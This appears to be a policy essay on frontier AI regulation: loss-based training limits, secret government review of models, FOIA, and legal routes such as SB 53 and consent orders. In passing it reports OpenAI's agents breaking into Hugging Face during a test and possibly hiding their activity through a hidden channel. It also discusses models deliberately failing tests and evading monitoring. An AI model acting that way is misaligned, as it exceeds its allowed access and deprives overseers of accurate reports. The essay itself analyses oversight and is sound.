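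OpenAI put GPT-3.5 at about 0.99 and GPT-4 at about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If these figures are natural logarithms of perplexity, as in the example, perplexity fell from 2.7 to 2.5 and then to 2.1. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, and wrote that "we may not be testing for them today". The best argument for the measure is that it could give warning of abilities nobody has written a test for.

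There may not be much time to agree on a limit. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted a trend to OpenAI's figures. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the older rate and less than five months at the newer one.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed OpenAI's data and published Anthropic's own. Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) set out these drawbacks.

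First, pretraining loss doesn't reflect what a model learns afterwards from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's overall measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, against 149 for o3. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, found the same pattern in GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which differed little in pretraining although they were released almost three years apart.

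Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could easily make its loss look worse without weakening the model. The third is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to cause unintended behaviour. Anthropic uses thousands of environments for this kind of training, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Citing Anthropic's reply, Lorica (2026) adds in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that companies could use the wait to find better training methods, so they might advance quickly once the limit was lifted.

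*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) also notes that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's, which lowers the average for each token. Suppose two models predict a 600-character passage equally well, and each model's values of −ln *p* add up to 120. If one model splits the passage into 120 tokens and the other into 160, they score 1.00 and 0.75, so only the second has crossed a limit of 0.80. Dividing by characters instead gives both models 0.20, and OpenAI staff replied that such an adjustment was not hard. Companies would also need a common test text. OpenAI measured its models on its own private code, which other developers can't use, and any text they could all see might end up in their training data.

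These objections apply more strongly to a ceiling than to a trigger. A developer that has to stop at 0.70 has a strong incentive to report 0.71. If crossing 0.70 only required it to notify CAISI and run more tests, it would gain much less by misreporting. Kaplan would track loss together with overall capability after training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These are sensible measures, though the last two are harder to measure than loss.

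The proposal also lacks a pass criterion. Pachocki's example of a milestone that would let developers continue is a successor to current methods of monitoring a model's written reasoning. Without a test of whether the successor works, each company could decide for itself that the milestone had been reached. Altman linked the idea to the Accord's promise to develop standards, so the companies could agree on a test in their regular meetings.

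### Acts, outcomes and companies' own plans

Once a model meets a trigger, the requirement can make the company take a specified action, achieve a specified outcome, or follow its own plan.

The example above specifies an act, so an examiner can check it from records and a developer knows exactly what to do. But a developer can perform the act perfectly and still release a dangerous model, and it has no reason to look for a better test than the one in the annex.

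A rule that specifies an outcome leaves the method to the company. American car safety rules, for example, limit the forces on a dummy in a crash test and leave much of the car's design to the manufacturer. The Accord's promise that models won't hack systems in unintended ways also specifies an outcome, but people could argue about whose intention counts. The wording "without the permission of the system's owner" would be easier to check.

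Outcome rules work best when failures are visible and survivable. A regulator can learn from a break-in at a statistics portal and fine the developer, but it can't wait for an engineered epidemic to find out whether a company's precautions were good enough. Khan similarly argues that liability comes too late to undo a catastrophe. The car rules avoid this problem by using a crash-test dummy, and AI regulators would likewise need a safe test that predicts the real harm.

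California mostly takes the third approach. SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. This suits a field where companies know more than officials, and it lets methods improve without a new law. It also turns a voluntary document into one that a company can violate. But a vague framework is hard to violate. Khan notes that an audit against a developer's own framework would not establish whether its public report was complete.

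A law can limit this weakness by specifying what a plan must contain and requiring companies to disclose changes. California requires a developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Under that rule, xAI could still have deleted its thresholds, but it would have had to explain why. A stronger law could also set a minimum, such as a few tests that every plan must include. Those tests could cover hacking and biological weapons, where at least some tests exist, and companies could use their own plans for dangers that nobody yet knows how to measure.

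### Why undefined terms defeat enforcement

Khan found that OpenAI's proposed federal framework never defines "severe risk", although its rules on testing, whistleblowers and liability all rely on the term. Suppose an engineer reports that a model helped testers through two of the five hardest steps in making a nerve agent, and the company then fires her. The law protects employees who report a severe risk, but the company argues that help with two of the five steps doesn't amount to one. A judge would find nothing in the text to settle the dispute, and other employees would see that their own protection is uncertain.

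A vague rule also tends to help the company in a penalty case, because American courts can set aside a penalty if the rule didn't give fair notice of what it prohibited. A cautious regulator may therefore bring only the most obvious cases, which for severe risks could mean waiting until somebody has been hurt.

California's law has a better definition. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. These include expert-level help with a biological or chemical weapon, and a model evading its developer's control. Lawyers can still argue about "foreseeable" and "material", but the law specifies how much harm counts and which kinds of incident qualify.

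Legislators often leave such definitions to an agency, which can take years to write them. In 2022, Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents at critical infrastructure, and Khan noted in June 2026 that officials still hadn't settled which incidents companies must report. Some terms can't be defined yet. Researchers have no agreed way to measure how far AI is improving itself, so a duty to keep that progress below a set level wouldn't bind anyone yet. A duty to report specified facts, such as the share of research code that AI writes, could start sooner.

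### Keeping precise rules up to date

The usual objection to precise requirements is that AI changes too fast for them, and the 10^26 figure is good evidence for this. President Biden's 2023 executive order used it to pick out models larger than almost any that then existed, and three years later most new Claude models were below it.

The duty to test a model before release, keep the logs and let an auditor repeat the work would have made sense in 2023 and still does, but the compute threshold and the list of tasks go out of date. Congress can therefore put the duties in the statute and let an agency set the numbers and tests. If the statute is vague instead, someone, often the developer, would still have to choose a number or a test before anyone could check compliance.

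Khan points out that the agency can change binding rules only through notice-and-comment rulemaking, which protects companies from sudden changes and the public from quiet deals. But the EPA's ordinary rules took about three years on average in Coglianese's comparison. If the compute needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, it would fall by a factor of 27 in that time.

Other legislatures have tried faster methods. The European Commission can change the 10^25 threshold by a delegated act, which takes effect unless the Parliament or the member states object within a few months. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year from 2027, but the legislature still has to pass them. Congress could go further by letting an agency lower a threshold immediately, for up to a year, while the agency takes comments on a permanent figure.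 Some developers would become subject to the law at short notice, but they would already know its requirements.

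## What to publish and what to keep secret

A precise requirement is of little use to outsiders who can't read it. When the White House finished the review framework in the summer of 2026, it kept the whole text private, although the executive order had classified only part of the scheme. Most critics agreed that some of the material should stay secret, so the dispute is mainly about which parts.

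### How the review framework stayed private

On 3 August, an unnamed White House official said the framework had been finished by the 1 August deadline. Axios reported that the White House would not disclose what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Executive Order 14409 classifies the benchmark and the threshold for covered models, but not the framework itself. The official seemed to accept this, but said calling things unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

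Five Democratic senators, including Mark Warner and Adam Schiff, wrote to the administration the same day to ask for a public framework. They wanted to know which agencies would decide and how a developer could appeal, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models*. They requested an unclassified reply within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary.

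On 4 August, officials went over the text with a group of companies and told them it would stay private. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reported that only companies that took part in the process would get the details. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 9 September that even those companies had to rely largely on memory, because officials did not let them scan or photograph the document. Yet officials also told the companies that they planned a public event to promote the framework later in August, according to Semafor.

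Leaks have since revealed some details. During a review, the model is reportedly kept in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it, and officials want to see versions close to launch. Campus Technology relayed a Politico report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had asked to keep running A/B tests, which compare versions of a model, without government interference, and that the White House had agreed. One of Axios' sources summed up the definition of a covered model as the government telling companies "you know what I mean".

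People who disagree about most AI policy objected to the secrecy. Forlini reported that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called it "baffling" and said the country couldn't regulate such an important technology with "secret, voluntary rules". Adam Thierer, who usually opposes AI regulation, expected the result to be "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than the Biden administration's approach. Representative Lori Trahan was disappointed that the White House had blocked publication of a framework that shapes access to the most advanced models. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, which is critical of the large technology companies, pointed out that the government's evaluations were secret too, so the public "can't scrutinize the quality or the relevance of the benchmarks" (AI Now Institute).

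On 9 September, 28 organisations asked Trump to release the text of the framework, in a letter led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology. The signatories ranged from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen. The White House has not released it since, and no complete copy seems to have leaked.

### The arguments for and against secrecy

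The White House did not answer when Semafor asked for its reasons. In *SCOOP*, an article for the conservative Daily Signal, Mitchell (2026) reports two defences of the decision: national security, and the fact that the document is still evolving.

National security is a strong reason to keep the tests themselves secret. As Campus Technology notes, detailed tests of offensive hacking could show attackers how to evaluate and improve their own systems. National security is also some reason to keep the list of trusted partners secret. If the list showed that a regional bank had early access to a model that is very good at hacking, a thief who couldn't get into the developer's network might try the bank's.

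Secrecy may also help a voluntary scheme attract participants. A developer that expects officials to reveal its release plans can decline to take part, and officials then learn nothing about its model. This is a reason to protect what companies submit, but not a reason to keep the framework secret. The framework is the government's own document, and publishing its general terms would not reveal a company's designs or release dates.

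The fact that the document is still changing is a weaker reason to keep it secret, because agencies routinely publish drafts. NIST is taking comments on a draft guide to AI testing and can change it afterwards. If the document were public, officials would have to defend each revision and might make fewer of them. But while it stays secret, a company that saw the text once in August can't easily tell whether it has changed.

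Critics mostly accept that parts of the system should stay secret. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a pro-technology think tank, told Mitchell that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but "no good reason to hide how the program works". Americans for Responsible Innovation and the other signatories conceded that officials might have to withhold parts.

Publication would help outsiders find mistakes. Axios learned from its sources in September that the framework has no process for publicly reporting incidents that advanced models cause before release. If the text had been public in August, readers would probably have noticed the omission at once, because OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face in July.

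The response to that attack also shows how outsiders can use information. On 26 August, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, and two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own analysis of about 1,300 agent transcripts. The groups found that some 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had taken part in the attack. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), from a non-profit group's lawsuit over the framework, argues that researchers now working on this kind of failure can't know whether the government's review tests for it.

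America's allies have a similar problem. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, asks whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The answer matters to Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests American models.

In *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret*, Rocco quotes Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, comparing AI with banking. Carson said that outside auditors need to understand what counts as a violation and that savers need to know their banks meet strong standards. The comparison is a good one, but it also supports some secrecy. American banking rules are public, but supervisors keep their ratings of each bank confidential, partly because a bad rating could start a run.

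### Which parts to publish

The banking example suggests separating the rules from the information that officials gather under them. A testing scheme has at least six layers, and each carries a different risk:

| Layer | Main risk of publishing it | Reasonable default |
|---|---|---|
| The duty: what developers and officials must do | Very little | Publish in full |
| The trigger: which models are covered | Developers stay just below it | Publish a simple screening threshold |
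| The test method | Attackers and developers learn what officials look for | Publish an outline |
| The test items | Misuse, and models that learn the answers | Keep secret, apart from some samples |
| The results | They reveal dangerous flaws or commercial secrets | Publish a summary after release |
| The existence and length of a review | They reveal an unreleased product | Publish after release, or at once if officials restrict a model |

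The duty is the easiest layer to publish, because an attacker gains almost nothing from reading that officials get up to 30 days of access or that a developer must log everyone who uses the model. The exact location of the secure computers would be more useful to an attacker, so it could go in a secret annex.

**Trigger.** If officials announced that the standards apply to any model that completes at least 60% of a set of hacking tasks, a developer might test carelessly and report 59%. Keeping the threshold secret makes that harder, but then an honest developer can't predict whether its model is covered. Officials could also change a secret threshold to favour a particular company without outsiders finding out.

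One compromise is to publish a threshold of, say, 40% on a screening test. A developer whose model scores above it must notify officials, who then use classified tests to decide whether the model needs a full review. To avoid notification, a developer would have to keep its model well below the level that worries officials, or hide much more of its ability. An auditor would still need to repeat the screening test, because a developer can fake a score of 39% as well as one of 59%.

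Officials could disclose that a test puts a model in a simulated company network and asks it to steal a file, without revealing the network's weaknesses. They should also disclose how many attempts the model gets, because outside researchers can't criticise that choice without knowing it. A model with a 10% chance of success on each independent attempt has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts (1 − 0.9^20). An evaluator who allowed only one attempt might therefore call the model fairly safe when an evaluator who allowed 20 probably wouldn't.

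The argument for secrecy is strongest for test items. They may themselves be dangerous, and a model that has seen the answers in training will get a meaningless score, which is why Scale AI withheld the questions in DualChem, the chemistry test it built with CAISI.

Officials can still publish a sample of tasks and use it to catch cheating. For example, they could randomly divide a benchmark of 200 tasks of similar difficulty into 50 public tasks and 150 secret ones. If a model completes 80% of the public tasks but only 50% of the secret ones, it has probably trained on the public ones. Chance alone would typically produce a gap of around seven or eight percentage points, and would be very unlikely to produce a gap of 30. Comparing the scores wouldn't catch a developer that trains its model to fail both kinds of task, so officials would need other checks for that.

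Timing matters most for test results. A report that a model can break into a certain brand of hospital software is much less dangerous once the manufacturer has fixed the flaw. Scores for an unreleased model are valuable to competitors, but much less so after launch, when anyone can test the model. Publishing a summary a few weeks after release would therefore give competitors little advantage.

The government has moved toward secrecy. In June 2026, the Trump administration reportedly directed CAISI to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). That account relied on unnamed sources, but ABC News also found in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research. If developers can still advertise that their models have been through a government review, customers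 may take this as a sign of safety, but Campus Technology points out that they won't know which tests officials ran or what counted as a pass.

The existence and length of a review can legitimately stay secret until the model comes out, because announcing a review when it begins would reveal to competitors that a new model is about a month from release. There is even less reason for secrecy when officials restrict a model that people already use, because every customer finds out when the service stops.

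### Export controls as a model

For decades, the US government has controlled exports of sensitive technology using published technical thresholds, such as key lengths for encryption, while keeping its assessment methods classified. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI Framework*, AI policy consultant De Mooy (2026) points to this precedent and proposes the same division for frontier models. Officials would keep their attack tests secret and publish a simpler measure that developers could use to tell whether to expect a review.

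Exporters can apply the US controls on AI chips without knowing what intelligence analysts think a foreign military might do with the chips. In its rules of October 2023, the Commerce Department set one of the thresholds at a "total processing performance" of 4,800. An exporter can calculate this figure from a chip's specifications by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives 312 × 16 = 4,992, so it needs a licence for many destinations.

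The same controls show how companies respond to a public threshold. The 2022 version covered a powerful chip only if it could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia then sold a version of the A100 to China that exchanged data at 400. The Commerce Department removed the connection-speed test a year later. Nvidia could design around the published rule, but everyone could see what had happened and officials could fix the rule.

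Frontier models fit this system less well than chips do, because a chip's speed is in its specifications, while nobody knows exactly how good a model is at hacking until someone tests it. A training compute threshold would be easy to publish as a screen, but Anthropic says that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations. Officials would therefore need a lower threshold, combined with a public capability test. De Mooy also calls compute only a screen, and wants officials to consider changes made to a model after training, how widely a company deploys it, and whether the company releases the weights.

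### De Mooy's five questions

De Mooy proposes judging the framework by whether a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress could answer five questions. The order and the leaks give these answers:

1. **What makes a model covered?** The order ties coverage to cyber capabilities and leaves the threshold secret. The leaked definition adds "state-of-the-art" abilities and national-security risk, and reportedly defines neither. A developer therefore can't reliably answer this question.
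2. **How long can a review last, and what happens when time runs out?** The order allows up to 30 days of access before release to trusted partners, but doesn't specify what would justify an extension. De Mooy wants a fixed maximum, after which the developer may release the model unless officials invoke a specific legal power. On paper the developer may already do so at any time, because it can decline the whole process.
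3. **Who decides who gets early access, and by what criteria?** Officials and developers choose the trusted partners together. De Mooy puts the number of approved organisations at roughly 100, but nobody has published the criteria, so a hospital or a small security company can't tell how to qualify.
4. **What can a developer do if it thinks a decision is wrong?** The order provides no appeal and creates no enforceable rights. De Mooy wants written reasons, a way out of any restriction, and an appeal to a different government authority.
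5. **What will the public be told, and when?** The order doesn't require officials to tell the public anything about a review. De Mooy asks for yearly statistics, an unclassified summary for Congress, and prompt notice when a review leads to a restriction.

Officials could answer most of these questions without revealing any test items. The hardest part is in the first question, because De Mooy wants developers to be able to predict before training ends whether a model will be covered. Developers can do this if the threshold is based on compute, but can only make an informed guess if it is based on capability. On the fourth question, the evidence against a model might be classified, in which case a developer would need staff with security clearances to read the full reasons.

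Yearly statistics can also reveal more than officials intend when there are few reviews. If officials report that six reviews took an average of 22 days, a company whose own two reviews took 10 days each can work out that the other four averaged 28. Reporting ranges, such as "most reviews took between two and four weeks", would reduce this problem.

Even excellent answers to all five questions wouldn't show that the framework works, because officials could publish them while running tests that miss the most dangerous abilities. De Mooy proposes consequences for officials who fail to report, such as notice to an inspector general or to Congress, and an expiry date for the scheme if the failures continue. But only someone with access to the classified material, such as a congressional committee or an independent panel, could check the quality of the tests.

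### What American law requires agencies to publish

Lawyers use the term "secret law" for rules that a government applies to people without letting them read the text. The main American safeguard is section 552 of title 5 of the US Code, better known as the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). Most people know it as the law that lets anyone request government records, but it also requires agencies to publish some material without a request:

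- Section 552(a)(1) requires agencies to put their general rules and policies in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. This includes "the nature and requirements of all formal and informal procedures available".
- Section 552(a)(2) requires them to post final decisions in individual cases, other policy statements, and instructions to staff that affect the public.

If an agency doesn't publish a rule in the Federal Register when it is required to, it generally can't enforce the rule against anyone who didn't actually know its terms in time. A developer fined for breaking an unpublished rule could use this as a defence. The defence would be weaker for a company that officials had briefed in August, because it had notice. It matters little for the review framework, since a developer that declines to take part faces no fine.

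The duty to publish may still apply, because a voluntary review is arguably an "informal procedure available" to developers, and that phrase isn't limited to compulsory procedures. But FOIA's exemptions also apply to this duty. In *Kennecott* (1996), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., also held that FOIA lets a judge order an agency to give records to the person who sued, but not to publish them in the Federal Register. State disclosure laws don't solve this problem, because they require developers to publish documents and can't compel federal officials.

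The practical route is therefore to request the framework and publish it. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, requested it in August and told Mitchell that final agency decisions like this were "textbook public records". Protect Democracy filed its own requests with four agencies on 7 August. Its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) reports that only one agency addressed the substance. The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), which coordinates cyber policy in the White House, replied that it would need more than 20 days. Protect Democracy sued on 1 September.

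The group asked for the framework's text, participants and legal authority, but not for the classified benchmark or threshold. It argued that the records would be useless if the courts moved at their usual pace, because developers release new models every few weeks or months and each release may go through the secret process. Later that month the White House science office released 132 pages with almost everything blacked out (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). Readers could learn little from them except that two senior science officials had taken part in the discussions.

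On 30 October, ONCD answered for all four agencies. It withheld all 30 records it listed, totaling 60 pages, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). One was a seven-page document dated 31 July, titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the refusal came despite a September agreement between the two sides.

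ONCD cited three FOIA exemptions for withholding the framework. One of them, Exemption 1, covers properly classified information, which is surprising because the White House official had implied in August that the document was unclassified. Officials may have classified it later, which the rules sometimes allow even after a request, or the document may mention the classified threshold. A mention of the threshold would justify blacking out a few lines, since FOIA requires agencies to release whatever they can reasonably separate from exempt material. ONCD says none of the seven pages contains anything it could separate.

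Exemption 3 of the Freedom of Information Act covers information that another statute protects. Exemption 5 covers privileged material within the government, such as drafts and internal advice. The Supreme Court held in *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck* (1975) that agencies can't use Exemption 5's protection for internal deliberations to hide the policies they actually apply. Officials had called the framework complete and presented it to companies, so it looks like a policy rather than a draft. The government could repeat its public explanation that the document is still evolving, which may help it more in court than it did in public.

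Exemption 5 can also protect communications with the president, so Hammond seems a little overconfident. But in 2013 a federal judge in Washington rejected that argument for withholding an unclassified presidential directive on foreign development, and warned against governing by "secret law". Protect Democracy has a reasonable chance of getting at least part of the framework on similar grounds, unless the court accepts that all seven pages are classified.

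### Standards that private bodies own

Sometimes a rule is public but depends on a privately written standard that people have to buy. This could happen in AI if an agency adopted the control standards that the Accord's signatories plan to agree on in January 2027. Courts in the United States and Europe have dealt with this problem in cases involving the American non-profit Public.Resource.Org.

In *ASTM v. Public.Resource.Org*, three standards organisations sued Public.Resource.Org for posting their copyrighted standards online. Government agencies had incorporated many of those standards into binding rules on matters such as fire safety. In September 2023, the federal appeals court in Washington held that posting the incorporated standards for non-commercial use was fair use, which copyright law permits. The organisations had little evidence that free copies had reduced their sales. The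 court did not decide whether a standard loses its copyright when it becomes law.

That ruling doesn't help anyone get the review framework. The ruling protects people who already have a copy and want to share it, but doesn't force anyone to hand one over. No law incorporates the framework, and US copyright doesn't cover works by federal officials anyway. If an agency did make the Accord companies' standards binding, a journalist who obtained them could rely on the case to post them. Section 552(a)(1) would also require the standards to be reasonably available to the companies they affected, though not necessarily free.

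The EU's Court of Justice went further in case C-588/21 P. Public.Resource.Org and an Irish group had asked the European Commission for four technical standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused, to protect the commercial interests of the bodies that owned them. In March 2024, the Court ruled for the two groups. It held that the standards were part of EU law and that the public interest in reading the law outweighed the owners' interests.

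Those toy standards were voluntary, but EU law presumes that a manufacturer that follows them has met the corresponding legal requirements. The court considered this benefit important enough to make the standards part of the law. By that reasoning, a voluntary scheme should be public if following it changes someone's legal position.

The European ruling doesn't bind American agencies, and completing the White House review doesn't appear to give a developer any legal advantage. Congress could create one by protecting developers who complete a review from lawsuits. A person harmed by a model could then lose a case because of rules they could never read, so any such law should require officials to publish the rules first.

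## Giving agreed terms legal force

The companies' signatures on the Accord probably did not create a contract. American courts generally look for an exchange, and the reported terms contain promises from six companies and nothing from the government in return. To make such promises enforceable, officials have to find a law that already covers them or persuade a legislature to pass one.

### Why an executive order is not enough

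President Trump could not order every developer to carry out the Accord, because no statute or constitutional power lets him impose those duties. The leading case on such orders is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952). President Truman had ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him that power.

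Where Congress has already passed a suitable law, officials can act quickly. On 12 June 2026, the government issued an export-control directive that blocked non-US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the think tank CSIS. Export statutes let officials restrict who receives sensitive technology, but they would be a poor basis for making a company hire an auditor or set up a board committee.

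A president can also set conditions for companies that sell to the government. In 1965, President Johnson ordered federal contractors not to discriminate in employment, and agencies wrote that requirement into their contracts. The order lasted almost sixty years, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

### Seven ways to make a promise binding

| Route | Legal basis | Who can enforce it | Remedy | Weak point |
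|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | A vote of the legislature | Usually an agency or attorney general | Fines and court orders | Slow to pass, and courts can strike it down |
| Agency rule | A statute that lets the agency make rules | The agency | Whatever the statute allows | No federal agency has general power over frontier models |
| Procurement contract | The government's power to choose what it buys | The agency that buys; whistleblowers in fraud cases | Cancellation, damages, a ban on future sales | Binds only companies that want the contract |
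| Consent order | A settlement with an agency or prosecutor | The agency or a court | Penalties for breaking the settlement | Officials need a case or other leverage first |
| Consumer-protection law | Bans on deceiving customers | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general, sometimes individuals | Court orders, fines, refunds | A company can avoid it by promising less |
| Securities disclosure | Bans on misleading investors | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and investors | Fines and damages | Protects investors, and silence is often legal |
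| Private lawsuit | Contract, negligence or a statute | Usually whoever suffered the harm | Damages and court orders | Comes after the harm, which may be hard to trace |

An agency could turn the Accord's four layers into a rule only if Congress had given it authority over the subject. Relying on an old, broadly worded statute for that authority has become riskier since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*. Judges now decide what an ambiguous statute means without deferring to the agency's reading.

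The government can use procurement contracts to make agreed safety terms binding without passing a new law. An agency that buys access to a model could require the seller to have its controls audited every year, and cancel the contract if it doesn't. Under the False Claims Act, a company that knowingly hides such a breach while billing the government can owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim. An employee who knows about the breach can file the lawsuit and receive up to 30% of the money recovered. But a developer can decline to sell to the government, and courts limit how far a president can use contracts to regulate. In 2021 and 2022, judges blocked much of President Biden's order requiring contractors' staff to be vaccinated against COVID-19.

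Consumer-protection law is the quickest way to give an existing promise legal force. If a company tells customers that it tests every model in a sealed environment but doesn't, it may have deceived them, even though no law required the promise. Florida used this approach when it sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026. EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) describes the state's claim that the company marketed ChatGPT as safe while the chatbot gave users dangerous advice. In September, Florida also asked the court to stop OpenAI from developing models without independent oversight.

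The FTC has the same kind of power nationally, and that month it confirmed it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible harm to consumers. But it generally can't fine a company for a first deception, and in 2021 the Supreme Court took away its usual way of winning refunds. The promise must also be specific. "We take safety seriously" is too vague for a court to call false, so this kind of law can give companies a reason to say little.

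A consent order can fill some of these gaps. The FTC accused Facebook of misleading users about privacy and in 2012 settled the case with an order that set out specific duties. In 2019, after the agency concluded that Facebook had broken the order, the company agreed to pay $5 billion. Such an order is probably the closest legal equivalent to a negotiated standard, since the company negotiates the text and then faces penalties for breaking it.

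California reached a similar agreement with OpenAI in October 2025. A charity controlled the company, so it needed the state attorney general, Rob Bonta, not to oppose its plan to restructure. This gave Bonta leverage over OpenAI that he didn't have over Google or Anthropic. He said in his office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that "extensive negotiations" had secured concessions, including that safety would be prioritised. The agreement was binding and required an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model, according to a Politico report relayed by Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). It didn't prevent OpenAI's agents from attacking Hugging Face less than nine months later.

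Securities law works much like consumer law, except that it bars companies from misleading investors. In 2023, the SEC sued SolarWinds, a software company that Russian hackers had broken into, partly over a statement on its website describing good security practices. A judge dismissed most of the case but let the claim about the website go ahead, so a safety framework on a developer's website could plausibly lead to a similar claim. The SEC dropped the case in November 2025. Investors can sue without the SEC, but they have to show that the false statement mattered to the share price. A company also faces less legal risk if it never mentions a safety problem than if it misdescribes it.

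Private contracts could also give safety standards legal force, though developers and governments have discussed this option less. A bank that buys an AI service could make the developer's published safety framework part of the contract. The bank could then sue if the developer ignored the framework, without waiting for any official to act. Small customers rarely have the bargaining power to get such a clause.

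### California's SB 53

California chose a statute, SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The framework must cover ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside evaluators, the security of model weights and the risks of models the developer uses only internally. But the developer only has to describe how it "approaches" each subject, and the law doesn't set a minimum level of safety.

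Large developers have several other duties:

- When they release a new frontier model, they publish a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part.
- Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use.
- They report a "critical safety incident" to that office within 15 days of discovering it. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours.
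- They must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether they follow their own framework. A reasonable statement made in good faith is exempt.

Developers may black out trade secrets and security details, but they must describe what they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. The public can't request the incident reports. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will produce an anonymised summary of them each year.

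The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny. A developer can incur the penalty for breaking its own framework, as well as for failing to publish one. Only the attorney general can sue for it.

The first public accusation came within six weeks. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had classed the model as high-risk for cybersecurity, and its framework called for extra safeguards against misbehaviour at that level. OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance", arguing that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were meant for models that could also act on their own for long periods. No penalty seems to have followed.

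KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* concluded that OpenAI had no duty to report the Hugging Face attack in July, because the state's law covers only incidents that kill, injure or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

That is probably right in practice, but the text leaves more room for argument. One category of incident requires no injury, only that a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The category excludes evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior", but OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking skill. If agents hid their activity from OpenAI, a prosecutor could argue that the company had to report it. OpenAI could reply that using a hidden channel isn't deception, or that the models weren't above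 the compute threshold. Reports are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI filed one anyway.

### Can a company rewrite its own promises?

Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stronger federal rules, argues that a company can discard a commitment under SB 53 "simply by publishing an updated policy". It adds that a company could write a framework that promises essentially nothing, and that the state has no systematic way to check compliance. Even if a developer found a catastrophic risk in a model already on sale, the law would not require it to reduce that risk. The group was arguing against copying the law nationally, though it accepts that SB 53 is a good first step.

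The law's defenders can answer part of this criticism. A developer must follow its framework while it is in force, so it can't excuse breaking a promise by deleting the promise later. If it makes a material change, it must publish honest reasons, since misleading ones could violate the law's ban on misleading statements. The framework must also continue to address all ten subjects. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, told KQED that he still considers it strong and that he had worked to produce a bill Governor Newsom would sign. Newsom had vetoed his previous one.

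This reply works better against a company that secretly breaks a promise than against one that openly weakens it. Suppose a developer's framework forbids release above a certain score on a biology test, and a new model exceeds it. The developer could raise the limit on 1 May, release the model on 2 May and publish its reasons on 31 May. The summary of risks that it must publish on release would probably reveal the high score, but if its reasons were honest, the attorney general would have little to prosecute. A legislature could close most of this gap by requiring developers to publish such a change 30 days before relying on it.

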